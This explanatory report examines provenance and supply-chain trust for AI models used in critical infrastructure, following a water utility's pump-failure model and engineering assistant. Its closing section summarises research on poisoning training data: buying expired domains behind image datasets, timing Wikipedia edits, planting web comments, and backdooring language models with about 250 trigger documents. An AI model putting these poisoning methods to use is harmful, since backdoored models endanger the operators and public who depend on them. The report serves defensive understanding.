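# Trust in the provenance of AI models and training data in critical infrastructure

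## What is an AI system in critical infrastructure made of, and who supplies the parts?

Critical infrastructure consists of the services whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. The operators of these services have long bought most of their equipment and software from outside firms, and they now buy artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through example data in a process called training. Operators rarely train models themselves. One company may have collected the data, another trained the model, and a third altered it before the sale. A model's provenance is the record of where the model and its data came from, who made them, and what each party did to them.

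An operator that connects a model to its pumps or control room relies on all of those parties, most of which it has never dealt with. Buyers of ordinary software and hardware have faced the same situation for decades, and they handle it with supply-chain security, a set of methods for checking parts that come from elsewhere. Much of it applies to AI unchanged, but the strongest check, rebuilding a product from source and comparing the result with what was supplied, mostly does not.

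### Two purchases by a water utility

A water utility serving a mid-sized city might buy two AI products. One is a small model that uses vibration, temperature and motor current readings from sensors on the utility's pumps to estimate each pump's probability of failing within the next 30 days. The other is an assistant for the engineers, built on a large language model (LLM), a model that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. Engineers can ask it what a valve manual specifies or have it draft a work order, but it cannot send commands to equipment.

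*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, includes a fictional case much like the pump model. In it, a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. For a water pump, a missed failure looks worse, because crews who rely on the model may have cut back their own inspections.

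The pump model has a fairly short history. Its provider (the organisation that supplies a model to the operator) makes monitoring equipment. The provider's data scientists trained the model on sensor and repair records from other customers. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using two years of the utility's own records. One company did most of the work and could, in principle, answer for it. The utility is also a supplier, and if its sensors were badly calibrated in those two years, the model was trained on inaccurate readings.

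The assistant has a longer supply chain. Its provider is a small software company that has never trained a language model from scratch. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that only a few organisations carry out this training, the most expensive kind, and that everyone else starts from what they release. The company therefore downloaded a model from Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site where anyone can download models and datasets). Three parties had contributed to the file it chose. A large AI developer trained the base model, from which the others derive, and published its weights. A consultancy then fine-tuned that model on engineering texts. Finally, a hobbyist quantized the consultancy's version, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. The software company knows the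 developer by reputation, has read the consultancy's web page, and knows the hobbyist only as a user name.

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, reports in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that different teams typically handle initial training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model sits in separate storage between these stages. If a storage folder has the wrong permissions, an insider can change the model's weights and affect every downstream product.

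The weights are only one part of what the utility has bought. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For the utility, these are roughly as follows.

| Component | Pump model | Engineers' assistant |
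|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sensor and repair records of the provider's other customers; two years of the utility's own | Web text, books and code behind the base model; the consultancy's engineering texts |
| Model | One small predictive model, trained by the provider | Base model, then a fine-tuned version, then a quantized one |
| Software | Alarm and training code; open-source machine-learning libraries | Program that runs the model; search index over the utility's manuals; input and output filters |
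| Infrastructure | A server at the utility; the provider's update server | Rented cloud machines; the model hub |
| Hardware | Sensors, a gateway, an ordinary processor | Graphics processors (GPUs) and their drivers |
| Third-party services | Remote support and yearly retraining | Cloud hosting; a service that scans paper manuals |

Most of the suppliers fall within the software row. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production, covering everything from data collection to answering a user's request. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those to their own dependencies gives 11,508 packages, and the whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code. The utility's assistant would use only a fraction of these packages, since no single product needs all 48 projects, but that is still more than anyone at the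 software company, let alone the utility, will ever look at.

Hardware matters because a new GPU driver can change the order or method of a calculation, and therefore the model's numerical output, even when the model file is unchanged. The search index works only with the embedding model that converted the manuals into searchable form, and no packaging tool records or enforces that pairing. If the software company updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the assistant will draw its answers from less relevant pages and show no error message.

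The software company could instead have rented access to a model hosted by a large developer, without ever holding a file. One powerful supplier would then replace the hobbyist and the consultancy in the chain. That developer can change the model behind the service whenever it likes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. OpenAI kept offering the older version under a dated name for some time, so customers who requested that name could avoid the change, while those who requested simply GPT-4 got the newer version. Prime numbers are a narrow test and GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about hosted models in general, but it does show that a product can change after purchase while its name stays the same.

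An operator may buy AI without intending to. CISA reports that some control equipment now comes with AI built in, for instance to predict changes in a power grid's frequency, and may need an internet connection to work. In that case, only the equipment maker has a list of the components, if one exists.

### Where in the plant the models run

Plant engineers describe their networks with the Purdue model, a diagram of levels that runs from the physical machinery at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The lower levels hold operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. CISA sorts the uses of AI by level, with a fairly clean split between predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

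Level 0 consists of sensors, valves and motors, which mainly contribute training data. Level 1 contains the local controllers, and some newer ones run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. Level 2 contains the local screens and systems that staff use to supervise a process, and models at this level check for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements that models use to predict maintenance needs. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where language models and AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) help with paperwork, planning and the analysis of data exported from the plant.

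The pump model therefore belongs at level 3 and the assistant at level 4. Their distance from the machinery offers some protection, though less than it appears to in the diagram. Nobody at level 4 can open a valve, but an engineer who reads a wrong pressure limit in the assistant's answer can enter it at level 2. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments.

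It is hard to establish how many operators use these systems. In the European Union, 34% of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies, according to Eurostat figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. In transport and storage, the share was roughly 12% or lower. These figures count any use of AI, so they would include a power company that only uses a chatbot to draft billing letters.

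The figures for water are lower. In WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of just 100 people in the industry, only 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Black & Veatch, an engineering consultancy, asked more than 600 people in and around US water utilities in 2026 to rate their expertise from 0 to 5, and data science and AI scored 1.78. In the same survey, 70% said they collect enough data but only 19% said they use it effectively. This matters for the pump model, because two years of badly kept repair records make poor training data. In AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), a summary of the American Water Works Association's yearly survey, 56% expect some benefit from generative AI and 49% have no policy on using AI. That survey is much larger, with 2,171 respondents by AWWA's count, but it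 asked about expectations. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) is older but has the best sampling. Of 49 large US utilities picked at random, 12 had used some form of AI, mostly as experiments or partial models.

Other surveys report much higher adoption. In one from S&P Global, 35% of energy and utilities companies call generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, and 27% say the same of AI agents. These figures are hard to reconcile with Eurostat's 34% for any use of AI, and part of the gap is probably due to companies describing their own progress. AI use is also growing in security. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* describes a 2026 survey in which 36% of critical-infrastructure organisations use AI to automate their response to incidents. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies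 Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) gives 87.7% for industrial cybersecurity, but the company sells such products, and its figure includes organisations that are only evaluating AI or planning to use it. Those that have deployed AI for several security functions make up 7.9%. AI is most likely now common in operators' offices, fairly common in their security teams, and still rare near the machinery. An operator that has not yet connected a model to its plant can still decide what it wants to know about the model before doing so.

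### Three questions inside the word "trust"

Suppose the utility's manager asks whether the assistant's model can be trusted. She may be asking any of these:

1. Is this the file that the developer released?
2. Did the developer make it in the way the developer says?
3. Will it behave acceptably here?

People tend to confuse the questions of whether a file is the right one, whether the account of its history is true, and whether the model works well, so they take a good answer to one as an answer to all. But a model can fail on any one of these alone. If someone replaces the quantized file on the hub overnight, the utility has the wrong file, even if the hobbyist was honest. If the consultancy says it used only published engineering standards but also used a scraped web forum, the utility has the right file with a false account of its history. The pump model may arrive intact with a true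 and complete history and still perform poorly, because nearly all the pumps in its training data moved clean water and a third of the utility's pumps move sewage. Conversely, a model of unknown origin might work without trouble for ten years.

Software engineers have tools for answering the questions about the file and how it was made. These tools are easiest to understand when applied to an ordinary program, such as the one that displays tank levels on the control-room screen.

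A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different result. If the program's maker publishes the hash, the utility can compute the hash of its downloaded copy and check that the two match. This works only if the utility has the true hash, and an intruder who can replace the program on a website can often replace the hash beside it.

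A digital signature addresses this problem. The maker holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a program, the maker computes its hash and transforms the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The utility now depends on the public key belonging to the maker, and on nobody having stolen the secret key or used it without authorization.

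Hashes and signatures check a file against its source, but they can't detect changes made before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes this point about datasets and applies it to models as well. To cover the earlier steps, the maker can add an attestation, which is a signed statement about how the file was produced, for example that build server B produced the file with hash H from version V of the source code. The signature proves who made the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on that party's honesty and the integrity of server B.

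A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. A utility uses it mainly when a flaw is found in a widely used component and it needs to know within hours which of its programs contain that component. The AI version also lists models and datasets. Either list will omit anything that the person or tool compiling it missed.

The strongest of the tools is the reproducible build, which the maker sets up so that anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same bytes. A university, competitor or customer can then compile the program on their own machine and compare its hash with the published program's. If the hashes match, they know the published program came from the published source without having to trust the maker.

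### SolarWinds and Thompson's compiler

An attack discovered in December 2020 shows why the stronger tools exist. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2019 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the company's systems and reached the server that built Orion. They installed a small program that waited for a build to begin, swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, let the compiler run, and restored the original file. SolarWinds then signed the result, as it did every release. Customers began installing it as a routine update in March 2020, and the company later estimated that up to 18,000 had done so.

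A customer who checked the signature found it valid because the file was the one SolarWinds had released. An auditor who read the source code in the company's archive would also have found nothing wrong, because the malicious lines existed only for the few minutes of each build. A second build on a clean machine would have produced different bytes and exposed the change. Cesarano and Monperrus put an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, in the same class. Attackers got in through a compromised component in LiteLLM's automated build system and published a release that stole passwords and keys.

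Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a deeper version of the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code into the form that a machine runs. Thompson first altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opens every account. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source would see the alteration. So he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source. After compiling this version once, he could remove both alterations from the source, because the altered compiler would put them back into every new copy of itself. Someone could then read all the source code of both programs without finding the secret password, even though it still worked.

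Programmers took about twenty years to find an answer. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, proposed translating the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file matches it byte for byte. The method assumes that translation is repeatable and that the same attacker has not tainted both compilers.

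### What changes when behaviour is learned

Thompson's argument concerns the gap between source code, which people can read, and the program that runs. In ordinary software this gap is narrow, and engineers know how to check that the program matches its source code. In an AI model the gap is much wider, even when no attacker is involved.

Before it bought the pump model, the utility used a rule that alerted the crew if vibration stayed above 7 millimetres per second for ten minutes. An engineer could read that rule and would see if someone had added "except for pump 14 on Sundays". The pump model consists of thousands of numbers, called weights, which the training process set to make the predictions fit the records. If the model ignores pump 14 on Sundays, many weights together cause it to do so, and none of them looks unusual on its own. Reading the training code wouldn't reveal the exception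 either, because the code would be the same with or without it.

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour no one can work out by inspection alone. The distinction is less sharp for small models. An engineer can understand a formula with five coefficients or a small decision tree, and an operator with a choice might well prefer one for that reason. Researchers have also learned to identify what some groups of weights inside language models do, but with billions of weights, this is still far from being able to read the model like a program. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that the effects of tampering can be gradual, and that changes to a few weights may have little visible effect until, past some point, the behaviour shifts sharply.

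The tools for verifying a file work almost unchanged for AI, because a model file has a hash like any other file. An attestation or a bill of materials can record which base model and datasets went into the assistant, provided that someone upstream wrote it down. Reproducible builds are harder to apply to models than to other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that developers release a model's components with instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and confirm it with a checksum. This works for fixed steps such as converting a file format, but it generally fails for training, since two runs of the same procedure give different weights. An intruder on a training cluster could therefore tamper with a model during training, as the SolarWinds intruders tampered with software during its build, and a clean second run would not expose the change because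 the hashes would differ anyway.

This makes the question about behaviour more important, which signatures and build records do not address. The utility can run the pump model on last year's data and count the failures it catches, but this tests the model only under last year's conditions and on the pumps the utility had then.

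## Where does training data come from, and how much of its origin is on record?

The utility cannot tell how a model will behave from its weights, so it has good reason to ask where the training data came from. The engineers' assistant was trained mostly on public web pages, and probably also on licensed collections and text from paid writers, chatbot users and other AI models. The pump model was trained on sensor readings and repair records, which raise different problems.

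### Who can change the data, and what record survives

Most of the text used to train language models comes from web crawls, in which a program visits pages and stores their contents. Developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, and some run their own crawlers. Anyone who controls a page can change what a crawler collects from it. Some datasets contain only links, and each developer downloads the linked content before training. Someone who buys an expired domain that the dataset links to can change what developers download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, puts the cost of controlling enough of such a dataset to corrupt it at roughly $1,000, and in some cases at $60. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month at known times, so a vandal can edit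 a page just before a snapshot, leaving other editors no time to undo the change.

A crawled page is usually recorded by its address and a date. A curator who publishes a list of links can include a hash of each item so that later downloaders can detect whether the content has been replaced. Hashes are less useful on the open web, because pages constantly change for harmless reasons and nobody holds a trusted original to compare them with.

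Publishers and data brokers license collections, such as news archives, to developers. Their staff could alter the files, but the developer has a contract showing whom it paid. That is a better record than developers have for any other outside source, though buyers of the finished model rarely see it.

Paid annotators, who often work for an outside vendor, write example answers or rank a model's answers. An annotator can alter only their own contributions, while a manager at the vendor could alter everyone's. The vendor has to know what each annotator did in order to pay them, so it probably keeps a record for a while.

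Developers also train on text from other models. Whoever chooses the generating model and writes its prompts controls this data. The record is often just that model's name, so tracing the data further requires knowing what that model was trained on.

Some companies train models on conversations with their users, so anyone with an account can contribute training data. The company's logs link each conversation to an account, but the company has a privacy reason to remove names and delete old logs. Once it does, nobody can trace a training example to its author.

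Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, argues that existing practices such as encryption, access controls and monitoring already cover many risks to AI data. They do not cover data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Access controls keep intruders away from data the developer already holds, but they cannot stop a crawler from collecting a web page that was already false.

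### What audits of public datasets found

Outsiders cannot audit private data, so most of the evidence concerns public datasets, and much of it concerns their licences. Licence records are a rough guide to how well provenance is recorded. If a dataset's licence was lost or changed as the dataset was passed on, other information about its origin probably was too.

The best-known early audit is by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning. For each dataset, they gathered every licence statement on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and in the dataset's own paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution or required derived datasets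 to keep the same terms.

More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites were unspecified. The auditors' search cut that share to 30%, so much of the missing information existed but was not recorded on those sites. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The audit covered only fine-tuning data. It also accepted the licences that dataset authors declared, so data scraped from a site without permission would have passed if its author had attached a clear licence.

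Later audits have not found much improvement. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. An older count of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), put the share at 14%, but the two samples differ too much to establish a decline. The declared names are also unreliable. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 12,514 dataset names from model pages and could match only 10,193 to an actual dataset. They also found that 3.5% of datasets labelled with licences that allow almost any use included the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications that used the resulting models had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

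The assistant's base model came from a large developer, but developers of base models often don't adequately disclose how they acquired their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 base model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, met 5.19 requirements on average and never more than 10. Releases that came with training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.07, partly because sharing those things itself earned points. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 disclosed how much training data they used, but only five adequately disclosed how the developer had acquired it.

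Newer models are often documented less well than their predecessors. Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with their predecessors and found that the documentation score fell in 11 cases and rose in six. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion of each, while its later reports describe the data only in broader terms. A low score means the published documents did not meet the requirement, so a developer may well have better records than it has published.

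### LAION-5B and the models nobody could list

LAION-5B shows why records need to track where a dataset is used as well as where it came from. LAION, a German nonprofit, built it from Common Crawl as a list of 5.8 billion links to images with captions. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day.

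LAION's record of what was in the dataset was good enough to repair it. Months earlier, LAION had computed hashes of the images to guard against swapped content. Child-protection organisations supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). It then released a corrected version.

No comparable record existed of the models trained on the dataset, so LAION could only post a notice urging everyone who used it to delete it or clean their own copies. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had been trained partly on it, and according to an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, many other commercial models, "perhaps hundreds", probably had been too. LAION had advised against using the data for finished industrial products but could not prevent it. Users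 must submit their affiliation before downloading the corrected version, which gives LAION a list of downloaders, but not of the models they train or the people they pass copies to.

The same could happen to the utility. Suppose someone finds falsified pressure limits in a public collection of engineering texts. The curator withdraws the collection, but the consultancy that fine-tuned the assistant's model may never hear about it, and the software company does not know which texts the consultancy used. If the flaw were in ordinary software, the utility could search its bills of materials for the affected component the same afternoon.

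### Datasheets, cards and metadata

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such records. The most thorough is the datasheet, a questionnaire by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in which a dataset's makers describe its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. LAION-5B had one. Datasheets work well for a single dataset but less well for a model that draws on hundreds, because someone would have to combine all the written answers. Longpre and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates a short summary card for any mix of the datasets they had traced.

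A dataset card is a dataset's description page on a hub, with a short machine-readable header for facts such as the licence. Model pages have similar fields for the base model and the training datasets. Software can follow these fields from page to page, as Jewitt and colleagues did, but the fields are optional, and most uploaders leave them blank. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have extensions that can list datasets and models alongside other components.

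The NSA and its partners go further, recommending that data owners hash and sign each original dataset, that everyone who changes it sign the revision, and that the history be kept in a ledger where entries can be added but not silently edited. For media files, they suggest content credentials, which are signed metadata about who made a file and how they edited it. They acknowledge that credentials cannot show whether the content is true. The same limit applies to every format here, since each stores only what somebody chose to record.

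### What developers must now publish

The European Union and California now require some disclosure of training data. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers must name each large dataset, state whether they licensed content, and list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. They must also cover user data and synthetic data, and give the amount of data for each medium in one of three bands. These bands are very wide. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a small open model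 with three billion parameters falls in the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems for public use. Goodwin (2026) reports that it requires documentation in 12 categories, including the general sources and approximate size of the training data. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and contains no compliance mechanism.

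Neither law covers the pump model, the product closer to the machinery, because it is neither general-purpose nor generative. For that model, the utility will learn only what it obtains by contract.

Compliance with the EU rule is patchy. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running count by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab found none. Those 46 include open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and IBM's Granite 4.1, the kind a small software company might use to build an assistant. When enforcement began in August 2026, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled.

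### One disclosure, read from a utility's side

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 2 September, the day before the company's newest model went on the EU market. It is about seven pages long.

| Source | What OpenAI discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, by name | Which version of Common Crawl; the names of all the others |
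| Licensed and private data | Partners supplied text, images, audio and video | The partners; a plain yes or no on licensing deals with rightsholders |
| Crawled pages | A crawler called GPTBot; a period from about March 2013 to May 2026; broad types of site | Every domain name |
| Users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | How much of the data this is |
| Other models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | The specialised internal and outside models |
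| Paid contributors | Professionals and vendors created examples of office work and other tasks | The vendors |

A utility could learn from this that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, so no consultancy or hobbyist altered OpenAI's base model to produce it. It was trained on output from at least three older models, so it may have picked up their errors. Its training data also includes chats from members of the public.

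But the utility could not find out whether the training data included the manuals for its valves, or an outdated edition of them. If someone later exposed a group of websites as fraudulent, the utility could not check whether OpenAI had crawled them. Someone else must have collected the oldest crawled pages, because OpenAI was founded in December 2015, yet the only crawler OpenAI names is its own.

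The NSA advises buyers to get assurances that a model's training data contains no known compromised data, and to be cautious with models that lack them. OpenAI's summary of its training data describes filters for quality, safety, personal information and illegal content, but gives no such assurance. The company may offer more to a large customer under contract. The AI Accountability Lab grades the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. These grades largely reflect the needs of copyright holders, but the D+ seems about right for an operator's purposes too. Better summaries exist, such as the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, which the lab grades A for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

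### The case for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to withhold this information. They run expensive experiments to choose and mix data, and a competitor who saw the mix could skip them. Licensing contracts may forbid a developer from naming its partners. A list of sources would also help anyone who wants to sue, and Longpre and colleagues think that growing copyright scrutiny already discourages developers from acknowledging where data came from. Publishing the data itself could expose people's private information. LAION removed several hundred links after Human Rights Watch warned that they might reveal such information about children. Disclosure could also create a security risk, because an attacker could use a full list of crawled domains to decide which names to buy when they lapse.

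Most of these arguments apply only to some kinds of disclosure. The privacy argument is strong against releasing raw conversations but weak against naming a public dataset. The trade-secret argument is stronger against publishing exact proportions than against naming sources. Open developers publish both, but they may have less to lose, so their example does not prove that disclosure would not harm OpenAI. Liability is a poor reason to withhold this information from customers, because a court could order changes to a product they depend on. xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court. Groups that support the law argue, in a reply published on their behalf by Tech Policy Press, that businesses cannot assess their own legal exposure from AI tools if they know nothing about the training data.

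A developer could instead open its records only to an independent auditor. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the list of sources, and answer narrow questions such as "Does the training data include any of these 2,236 links?" Only the utility would get the yes-or-no answers. This would address the trade-secret and security concerns almost completely, and the contractual concern if the licences allow for auditors. It would do less to address liability, since a court might compel the auditor to testify. It would also fix much of the LAION problem if the auditor kept an index of hashes and searched it whenever someone reported bad data. However, the auditor would see only the data the developer presents, and would need separate evidence that the model was trained on it.

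### Sensor records from the plant

The pump model's data has a shorter history, and the utility owns part of it. Technicians, contractors and anyone with write access to the historian could alter the readings. For each reading, the historian normally keeps a sensor name, a time and a value, sometimes with a quality flag. It does not normally keep the context needed to interpret the value, such as when someone last calibrated the sensor or moved it to another bearing. A sensor stuck at 2 millimetres per second makes the pump look very steady. If a crew fits a replacement that reports in inches per second, vibration appears to fall by 96%. Hashes and signatures would reveal later changes to these readings, but not errors already present when they were recorded.

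Failures are also scarce. Suppose the utility runs 80 pumps and six of them failed during the two years on record. At one reading per pump per day, that gives 58,400 readings, and only 180 of them fall in the 30 days before a failure. A model that never gave a warning would be right for 99.7% of readings. The share of failures caught is a better measure, but a model that catches five out of six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, at 95% confidence. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse, because crews replace worn pumps before they break, which leaves fewer failures to record.

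Examples of dangerous states are even rarer, because no utility will run a large pump dry or let a motor burn out to collect them. Providers can instead pool data from many customers, simulate failures or break pumps on a test rig. Each method adds details that the provider should document, such as the equipment at the other plants and the assumptions in the simulator.

Conditions also change after training, which engineers call data drift. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in a model's accuracy usually mean drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean an attack. This rule could mislead operators at a pumping station, because an ordinary sensor replacement causes an abrupt jump and a patient intruder can shift readings slowly. If someone filed a work order for the replacement, the utility can trace the jump to it. The utility can also ask the technicians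 who fitted the sensors on its own pumps, but it can ask only the provider about the pumps of the provider's other customers.

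## What can someone do who controls a small part of the training data?

Training data for a language model comes from so many places that an outsider can usually gain control of some of it. Researchers have tested whether controlling a small part is enough to change the model, mostly by planting backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. On all other inputs the model works normally, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

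### Getting into the dataset

The costs that the NSA quotes for corrupting a list of links come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They studied ten datasets that contain the web addresses of images but not the images. They looked up every domain in the lists, noted which had expired, and checked the prices of those for sale. An attacker who spent $60 on expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

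The lapsed domains mattered because people were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests that came in. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60% of cases, the model mislabeled a picture they had chosen in advance, giving it the wrong label they wanted.

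"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also examines timed edits to Wikipedia. The researchers could usually use the public edit history to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when Wikipedia's periodic archive would copy a given article. They compared this with the time editors take to undo vandalism, and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For some smaller languages the figure was as high as 25%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker below these numbers.

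As a defence, six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after their warning had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that Wikipedia's articles be copied in random order, or that each snapshot be held for a day so that editors can remove vandalism first. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

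With the hash check on, the download tool discards any image that someone has swapped since the curator computed the hashes, but it accepts one that an attacker had poisoned before then. The check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless.

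Hashes do not help with ordinary web pages, many of which let strangers add text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on a web page would end up in a training dataset. In a sample of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers inserted comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the software that one open developer uses to prepare its data. The step that extracts plain text kept 72% of the inserted comments, and the filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%, the estimated share of crawled pages where an inserted comment would reach the dataset.

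At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the dataset would need to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments. Automated posting tools can manage that. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate ignores spam protection that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers filter their data differently. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements, because their text loads separately, after a crawler like Common Crawl's has saved the page.

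### How many documents it takes

The target of 250 comes from an October 2025 experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

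The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more data, so each size received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

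The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the model's text was with the trigger than without it. On their scale, an increase of 50 already means visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

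The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poisoned share is therefore:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual data | 6 billion tokens | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights, usual data | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights, usual data | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

About one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data was poisoned, yet the backdoor worked as well as it did in the smallest model. Adding more clean data did not weaken the attack. This is a problem for developers because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to add text, while the amount of text the attacker needs stays about the same.

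It is less clear what this means for the models that operators buy. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and many commercial models are much larger. Gibberish is also easy to teach and fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the behaviour persists through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Some developers also have another model rewrite their web data before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose.

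### A backdoor that runs commands

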